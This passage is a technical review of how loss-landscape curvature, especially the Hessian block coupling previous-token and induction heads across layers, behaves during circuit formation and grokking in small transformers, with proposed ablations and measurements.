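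The main reason is that a block-diagonal optimiser still uses the exact gradient, which already depends on how the layers interact. In the two-weight example, the gradient for b is −a(1 − ab), so b moves faster once a has grown, and plain gradient descent solves the problem without curvature information. An ablation may therefore show no loss in performance even when the cross-layer block is large or growing.

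A costly ablation would be ambiguous as well, because the layerwise update also overshoots when two heads raise the same logit independently.

Apart from Wolinski's, these ablations use the Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix in both arms, so neither arm contains the residual part of the Hessian, which includes the K-composition term. Within one update of Abreu and colleagues' full method, the linearised network adds the separate effects of changing the earlier head's W_O′ and the later head's W_K. The product ΔW_K ΔW_O′ enters only when the method linearises the network again for the next update. Abreu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the exact cross-entropy loss instead of its quadratic approximation. It performed about the same, but it also linearises the network.

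One of their reference runs comes closer to testing the missing part. It uses Muon to train the real network with 128 sequences per step, and they treat its loss as the best their Gauss-Newton method could reach. Any gap between the two losses includes the effect of the K-composition term, but also the effects of every other way the network is nonlinear in its weights, so it can't be attributed to a circuit.

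A delay in forming induction heads could also be hard to detect. The small models of Olsson and colleagues formed these heads after about 1 to 3 billion tokens. If the same count applied here, the heads would form between the 4th and 12th of the full method's 54 updates, and between the 8th and 24th of the layerwise version's 78. Token counts from training with ordinary batches are only a rough guide for batches this large, but the transition would probably take few updates with either method. Abreu and colleagues report the loss but not the behaviour of individual heads. If the layerwise version formed its induction heads several updates late and then caught up, the number of updates needed to reach a loss of 3.25 would hardly change.

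### An ablation that could test the claim

The two-layer attention-only transformer from the measurement protocol would suit this purpose better than a twelve-layer model. It has only one pair of layers, so the layerwise version removes exactly the curvature between them. Removing one pair of cross-layer blocks is harder in a deeper model, because the remaining matrix can have negative eigenvalues. For example, if three layers have one weight each and all nine entries of G are 1, setting the entries between the first two layers to zero gives an eigenvalue of 1 − √2, or about −0.41, and the quadratic expression no longer has a minimum.

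Both versions should start from the same checkpoint, well before the transition, and use batches small enough to allow several hundred updates. After every update, the researchers would record each head's prefix-matching score, the loss on repeated random tokens, and the loss on ordinary text without repeated passages. The loss on ordinary text shows how much the ablation slows learning in general.

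Suppose that the layerwise version needs 1.4 times as many updates to reach any given loss on text without repeats. If its induction heads also take 1.4 times as many updates to form, the circuit depends on cross-layer curvature no more than the rest of the model does. If they take three times as many, and the delay exceeds the variation between random seeds, the Gauss-Newton coupling between the layers matters especially for this circuit. If the heads form at the same time in both versions, the circuit can form without this curvature, but finding out whether the cross-layer block grows would still require measuring it.

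Testing the K-composition term requires an optimiser that uses the exact Hessian and can handle its negative eigenvalues. Dauphin and colleagues proposed one in 2014, the saddle-free Newton method, which replaces each eigenvalue with its absolute value before inverting the matrix. The small transformer has only 8,192 relevant weights for one pair of heads, so the eigenvalues are easy to compute once the block is known. A simple test would be to apply this method to those weights and an ordinary optimiser to the rest, with and without the cross-layer block. A preliminary run could identify the pair, although changing the optimiser may change which heads fill the two roles.

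Discarding cross-layer curvature can also speed up the transition. Near the saddle of the two-weight example, with a = b = 0.01, the exact Hessian has an eigenvalue close to −1 along the gradient, and the saddle-free step roughly doubles both weights. Without the cross entry, the curvature appears to be only 0.0001, and the step carries both weights to about 100. A line search would cut them back to 1 and solve the problem in one update, while the exact Hessian would need several. In a transformer, the line search must suit all the other weights too, which would probably rule out so long a step. Researchers should therefore count either an earlier or a later transition as evidence that the cross-layer block affects it, and should decide in advance how large a shift they require.

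## Curvature tracked through transitions

An ablation tests what happens when an optimiser ignores part of the curvature, but does not record how the curvature changes. Several groups have measured curvature, or a proxy for it, while a network went through a transition. Whether their results bear on a two-layer circuit depends on whether the measure responds to cross-layer blocks and separates them from the rest of the Hessian.

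### Hessian statistics and the local learning coefficient

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed two small transformers through training. One was a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression in context. It saw pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output.

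They tracked the local learning coefficient, a measure from singular learning theory, which studies statistical models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. The volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is less than ε above it shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks, and λ is the coefficient. For one weight w with loss w², these settings span a width of 2√ε, so λ is ½. For the loss w⁴, λ is ¼, and a weight that does not affect the loss contributes 0. The contributions of independent weights add, so a low coefficient means that the weights can move in many ways without changing the loss much.

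To estimate λ, Hoogland and colleagues took noisy gradient steps around the current weights, with a pull of strength γ that kept the samples nearby. The estimate is k times how much higher the loss is, on average, at the samples than at the current weights, where k sets how strongly the loss guides the sampling. They divided training into stages at the plateaus in the curve of these estimates over training. In the regression model, this gave boundaries at about 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 steps.

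For the same model, they estimated the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its diagonal entries) and its largest eigenvalues, but these estimates revealed only one of the four boundaries. The curvature and the coefficient rose together early in the second stage. From about step 20,000, the curvature fell while the coefficient kept rising. Both fell early in the third stage, and the curvature began to rise again at about step 120,000.

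Hoogland and colleagues explain the difference by the fact that the largest eigenvalues dominate these Hessian statistics, while the coefficient depends on the many directions with little or no curvature. A quadratic approximation makes this concrete. Where the gradient is negligible, an eigenvalue h of the Hessian adds

½ · kh / (kh + γ)

to the estimated coefficient. In their regression settings k and γ were equal, so one direction with h = 100 adds about 0.5, whereas a hundred directions with h = 1 add 25 in total. Both cases add 100 to the trace. The Hessian also cannot distinguish a direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ from one in which it does not rise at all.

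The trace is also unsuitable for detecting a two-layer circuit because it sums only diagonal entries, so setting every cross-layer block to zero would leave it unchanged. At the saddle of the two-weight example, the trace is 0 although the cross entry is −1. The largest eigenvalue can depend on cross-layer blocks, but it does not show which blocks produce it. Cross-layer blocks may therefore change even when these two statistics fail to detect a circuit.

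The regression model is also the wrong model for a test of induction, and Hoogland and colleagues describe the Hessian comparison only for that model. Induction formed in their language model, for which they report the learning coefficient alongside other measurements:

| Steps | Learning coefficient | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Rises | Learns which token tends to follow which |
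| 900–6,500 | Rises | Learns common short phrases, and the future circuit's heads begin to compose |
| 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |

The same four stages appeared with all five random seeds. During the second stage, the heads that later formed the circuit started to read from and write to shared directions of the residual stream, before the circuit was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. The weights of the two layers had begun to align thousands of steps before the induction heads appeared, so the coupling between W_Q and W_V′, which contains the product W_K W_O′, could grow early. But a composition score depends only on the weights, while the Hessian block also depends on the score gradients and the data, so the alignment does not establish that the block grew.

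Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall in the third stage may reflect interaction between heads. If the weights of two heads can compensate for each other, the model gains directions in weight space along which the loss does not change, and the coefficient falls. Many other changes would also lower it, and they cannot be distinguished using a single number for the whole model.

### Separate and joint coefficients for two heads

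Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the coefficient separately for each head of the same kind of language model by sampling only that head's weights and holding the rest fixed. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and later diverged. Clustering the curves by shape grouped the heads by function into previous-token heads, induction heads, and heads that memorise common phrases. Among the second-layer heads, those that followed simple rules such as induction ended with lower coefficients than those that memorised many phrases.

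Wang, Hoogland and colleagues also varied the text on which they measured the loss. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Removing that head mainly hurt predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which agrees with the measurement. They also measured the loss on text generated by a one-layer transformer, to isolate patterns that one layer can predict. The coefficients on this text began to fall below those on ordinary text at about the time the previous-token heads developed. They used this divergence to look for cooperation between layers and found evidence of a second multi-layer circuit, which predicts phrases of three or four tokens.

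Like a diagonal Hessian block, a coefficient for one head depends on the current weights of the other heads but does not measure what happens when two heads change together. Measuring that would require sampling the weights of both heads together and comparing the joint coefficient with the sum of the separate ones. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues report the coefficients head by head, and there appears to be no published comparison of this kind for a previous-token head and an induction head. They compare their results with Hessian-based methods in an appendix, but any Hessian statistic computed for one head at a time describes only a diagonal block.

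Small examples indicate what the comparison could reveal. Each row of the table gives the exact coefficients at a minimum.

| Loss | Minimum | a alone | b alone | a and b together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(1 − a)² + ½(1 − b)² | a = b = 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| ½(1 − ab)² | a = b = 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½(1 − a − b)² | a = b = ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½(ab)² | a = b = 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

If the weights do not interact, the joint coefficient equals the sum. In the second row it is smaller, because increasing one weight can make up for decreasing the other. The third row has the same values even though the weights' effects only add, as when two heads raise the same logit without composing. A low joint coefficient therefore does not prove composition. In the last row the joint coefficient exceeds the sum. Changing either weight alone does not affect the loss, and the Hessian at this minimum is zero, so the coefficient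 detects an interaction that no Hessian block contains.

During a transition, the model is not at a minimum, and the theory behind the coefficient does not strictly apply. The estimate can still be informative. If the pull is strong and the gradient is small, expanding the quadratic approximation gives

joint estimate − sum of separate estimates ≈ −(k/γ)² ‖H₁₂‖_F²,

where H₁₂ is the cross-layer block between the two heads. At the saddle of the two-weight example, with γ = 2k and both large, each separate estimate is 0 and the joint estimate is −⅓. (The formula gives −¼, because it keeps only the leading term.) Three sampling runs per checkpoint could therefore estimate the norm of the block without computing any second derivatives.

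The difference between a joint estimate and a sum would have to exceed the sampling noise. In the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, the standard deviation between repeated estimates averaged 4.2 over training. The difference also depends on the values of the estimates, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values.

### Clamping activations during training

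Singh and colleagues provide evidence of dependence between layers without measuring curvature. They clamped chosen activations at ideal values throughout training and found that a perfect first layer shortened the induction transition to just over a third of its length. This result relates directly to the cross-layer block, because when one weight moves, the change in another weight's gradient equals the integral of their Hessian cross entry along the path of the movement. In the two-weight example at a = 0, the gradient for a is −b, so clamping b at 1 instead of 0 changes this gradient from 0 to −1. That change is the integral of the cross entry, −1, as b goes from 0 to 1. A clamp therefore detects the dependence under a large change, whereas the Hessian describes it for small changes.

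The correspondence is not exact in a transformer, because clamping fixes activations and there may be no setting of the first layer's weights that produces the ideal ones. The result is also a training curve for the whole run, so it cannot show when the dependence arose or whether it grew when the circuit formed.

Singh and colleagues also removed the first layer's direct contribution to the output of the trained model, leaving its contribution to the second layer intact. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, though the same removal did more damage earlier in training. At the end of training, then, the first layer affects the predictions almost entirely through the second. Any curvature that couples the layers at that point must arise mainly because the second layer's computation depends on the first layer's output, not because both layers add to the same logits independently.

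The many-to-many wiring between previous-token and induction heads already complicates the choice of a pair to measure, and Singh and colleagues also found redundancy. Each previous-token head alone was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better than chance accuracy. When they removed all but one of the second-layer heads throughout training, whichever head they kept still learned the task, but later than the full network did. When they removed only the strongest induction head from the fully trained network, accuracy was still about 98%, because the weaker heads together compensated. The block for a single pair could therefore stay small even if the two layers as a whole were strongly coupled.

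Heads in the same layer also affected one another's timing. The second induction head to emerge in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone. A rise in curvature for one pair of heads could therefore depend on the progress of other heads in the same layer.

### Negative curvature on a plateau

The published work closest to this question measures the extreme eigenvalues of a whole transformer's Hessian through a transition. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained a four-layer transformer with about 600,000 weights on an artificial lookup task. Each six-character string has K possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which is correct. The model first ignores the selector and predicts the K answers with equal probability, which holds the loss at log K, or 3.0 nats for K = 20. After a plateau it learns to use the selector, and the loss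 drops towards zero. Halfway through the plateau, the model had learned none of 200 sampled strings, so it did not learn them one by one.

During the plateau at K = 20, the largest eigenvalue was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005. The smallest became positive once the model had converged. The plateau therefore has a very weak downward direction, as in the reduced models, and is not a minimum. Successive weight changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.04 on the plateau, close to that of a random walk, and about 0.8 during the drop.

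Unlike the trace, the smallest eigenvalue of the full Hessian depends on its cross-layer blocks. No diagonal block can have an eigenvalue below it, so no layer had downward curvature stronger than 0.005 on its own. One layer's block might already contain nearly all the downward curvature, or the curvature might arise only when layers change together. Recomputing the smallest eigenvalue with the cross-layer blocks set to zero would distinguish these cases, but Sahasrabudhe does not report this. Removing heads identified one first-layer head as the most important for routing the selector, since its removal raised the loss by 1.72 nats, compared with 1.07 for the next head. Neither the eigenvalue nor the head removals establish which layers have to change together.

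These numbers are a reason to prefer the test protocol's comparison of lowest eigenvalues to its comparison of norms, because a block's norm depends mostly on its strongest directions. If the directions that lead off a plateau have a curvature of −0.005 while others have a curvature near 3, the cross-layer coupling that produces the negative curvature could change tenfold without noticeably changing the norm of a layer-sized block.

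The weak curvature also cannot by itself explain how the models escaped the plateau. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, movement along a direction with curvature −0.005 would grow by a factor of e only every 200,000 steps, yet the models left the plateau within thousands. They were trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step and so moves much faster along shallow directions. Sahasrabudhe found that higher learning rates lengthened the plateau, from 2,100 steps at 0.0003 to 7,550 at 0.002, and interprets this as noise keeping the model there.

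Most results come from single seeds. For K = 20, the model leaves the plateau after 3,200 steps in one experiment and about 8,700 in another, so the timing of any single run is unreliable.

### Gradient order during grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, learns to solve new ones. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) looked for an early signal of this change in two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights. The tasks were six arithmetic operations modulo 97, and four led to grokking.

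The signal uses two batches of training examples, A and B. Xu takes a gradient step on A and then one on B, starts again from the same weights and takes the steps in the opposite order, and compares the two end points. For small steps of size η, the difference is

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian on each batch. Dividing its length by η²‖g_A‖‖g_B‖ gives the commutator defect, which Xu uses as a measure of curvature that requires no second derivatives.

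The defect was 10 to 1,000 times higher in the runs that grokked than in the controls. At a learning rate of 0.001, it began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before the model generalised, at roughly 1,900 to 3,400 steps. It also rose 30- to 50-fold for the two operations that did not grok, so a rise does not mean that generalisation will follow.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) extends the method to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in the Dyck task, it tracks how deeply a sequence of parentheses is nested. Twelve of 13 SCAN runs grokked. The defect rose before grokking in 11 of them, and the other had no detectable rise. The table of Dyck runs lists 15 that grokked, all with an earlier rise, although the text sometimes gives 14.

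The defect's rise can be a poor predictor of when grokking happens, even though it always comes first. In the three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the defect crossed its threshold at step 200, but the runs grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Across the full SCAN and Dyck sweeps, the lead time between the crossing and grokking ranged from 17% to 98% of the steps from the start of training to grokking.

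Reading the defect as curvature has a more basic problem. Its numerator is proportional to the size of the gradients and its denominator to the square of that size, so halving both gradients doubles the defect even if the Hessian stays the same. Identical batches also always give a defect of zero, however strongly the loss curves. The two-weight example shows both effects. Suppose the target is 1.1 in batch A and 0.9 in batch B, and a = b.

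| ab | Cross entry | Largest eigenvalue in size | Commutator defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.98 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 8.4 |

The defect grows about 290-fold between the first row and the last, while the largest eigenvalue grows only 1.4-fold. Near the saddle, where the cross entry is strongest, the defect almost vanishes because H_B g_A and H_A g_B nearly cancel. Near the minimum, it grows large because the gradients shrink. Xu's networks use a cross-entropy loss, under which the curvature shrinks along with the errors, so the distortion there may be smaller. Even so, a 1,000-fold rise in the defect is not evidence of a 1,000-fold rise in curvature.

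Xu also intervened on training. On the modular arithmetic tasks, increasing the defect had no effect, while removing the part of the gradient outside the main directions of the weight trajectory prevented grokking. On the Dyck task, increasing the defect sped up grokking by about 50%. On SCAN, mild noise sped it up by about 32%, but a large one-time push stopped the network from grokking within the training budget. Xu concludes that movement outside the main directions is necessary for grokking in all three settings. This is consistent with curvature playing a role but doesn't establish that it does, since confining a network to a few directions would probably slow learning anyway.

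The commutator defect is computed over all weights together, so it does not isolate individual layer blocks. The layer 1 part of H_B g_A is the sum of H_B,11 g_A,1, from the layer's own block, and H_B,12 g_A,2, from the cross-layer block, and the defect mixes the two. They could be separated by taking the step on batch A in layer 2 only and recording how much layer 1's gradient on batch B changes. To first order the change is −ηH_B,12 g_A,2, which contains only the cross-layer term. Like Wolinski's interaction matrix, this measurement would test the block only along the direction in which layer 2 is moving.

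### Coupling between neurons during grokking

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, computed second derivatives directly as a network grokked. The network has 500 hidden neurons that square their inputs, and it learns addition modulo 97. It is not a transformer. They describe each neuron i by a single number s_i, the sum of its squared incoming and outgoing weights. The coupling J_ij is the second derivative of the loss with respect to s_i and s_j. They measured it at 13 points between epochs 115 and 175, around the steepest rise in test accuracy at epoch 145, and repeated this for five strengths of weight decay.

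For two different neurons the coupling has an exact formula,

J_ij = (σ_i·σ_j)(w_i·w_j) / (2 n s_i s_j),

where σ_i lists neuron i's activations over the training examples, w_i contains its outgoing weights, and n is the number of target values. Two neurons couple strongly if they respond to the same examples and push the outputs in the same direction.

Chen, Wang and colleagues ordered the neurons so that strongly coupled ones were neighbours. At epoch 145, the mean coupling of the closest 2.5% of pairs was 2.1 times that of the most distant 2.5%, whereas a random order gave no difference. They then merged neighbouring neurons and used the change in their couplings to predict how several quantities scale near the transition. The predictions agreed with direct measurements to within 1–10%. The team did not use the coupling matrix to test whether couplings grow before the network generalises.

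All 500 neurons are in the same hidden layer, and each s_i combines weights from both sides of it. J therefore mixes derivatives within layers with derivatives between them, so it is not a layer-by-layer block either. The formula contains no prediction error. The output is linear in the scaling of each neuron's activation, so the coupling between two different neurons is purely a Gauss-Newton term. A matrix of this kind would miss the K-composition term, which belongs to the residual part. Scaling each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights separately would give a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with a true cross-layer block, including a residual part where the incoming and outgoing weights belong to the same neuron.

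### The missing direct measurement

No published study appears to have measured the Hessian block between a previous-token head and an induction head through the transition in which the circuit forms. The closest work studies either curvature or induction heads, or studies both but leaves out the curvature between layers. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), for example, uses the Hessian to trace induction heads back to the training examples that produced them. It treats a head's output matrix and value matrix as separate blocks, so it omits coupling even within a single head.

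Studies of when induction heads appear usually track the model's behaviour rather than the curvature of its loss. Olsson and colleagues plotted how the losses on individual tokens change during training, reduced to two dimensions, and found that the path of every model with more than one layer turns abruptly when induction heads form. The path describes the model's predictions, so a turn in it does not show which blocks of the Hessian changed.

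Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, did not measure curvature, but they make a direct measurement easier to plan. They trained GPT-2-type models with different batch sizes B and context lengths C and found that induction heads form after about

e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

training tokens, whatever the size of the model. The predictions correlated with observations at r = 0.986 for models of 50 million to 7 billion weights. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Checkpoints can then be concentrated around that point without a preliminary run. This spacing matters because their own saved checkpoints are 10 million tokens apart in that range, which is about 600 updates and probably too coarse to follow a coupling that changes sign.

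Their experiments also include the control required for the test protocol, a run in which no induction head forms. Induction heads did not appear with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of the text chunks contained a natural repetition of a token pair. The second control is better because it keeps the architecture, batch size and context length the same, although it changes the training text.

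Aoyama and colleagues found that, among public models, only the Pythia family has checkpoints early enough to study how induction heads emerge. OLMo's first checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed. Researchers could therefore measure the cross-layer Hessian block in Pythia without training a model. However, Pythia's layers use normalisation and feed-forward networks, so a small attention-only model would give a cleaner first result.
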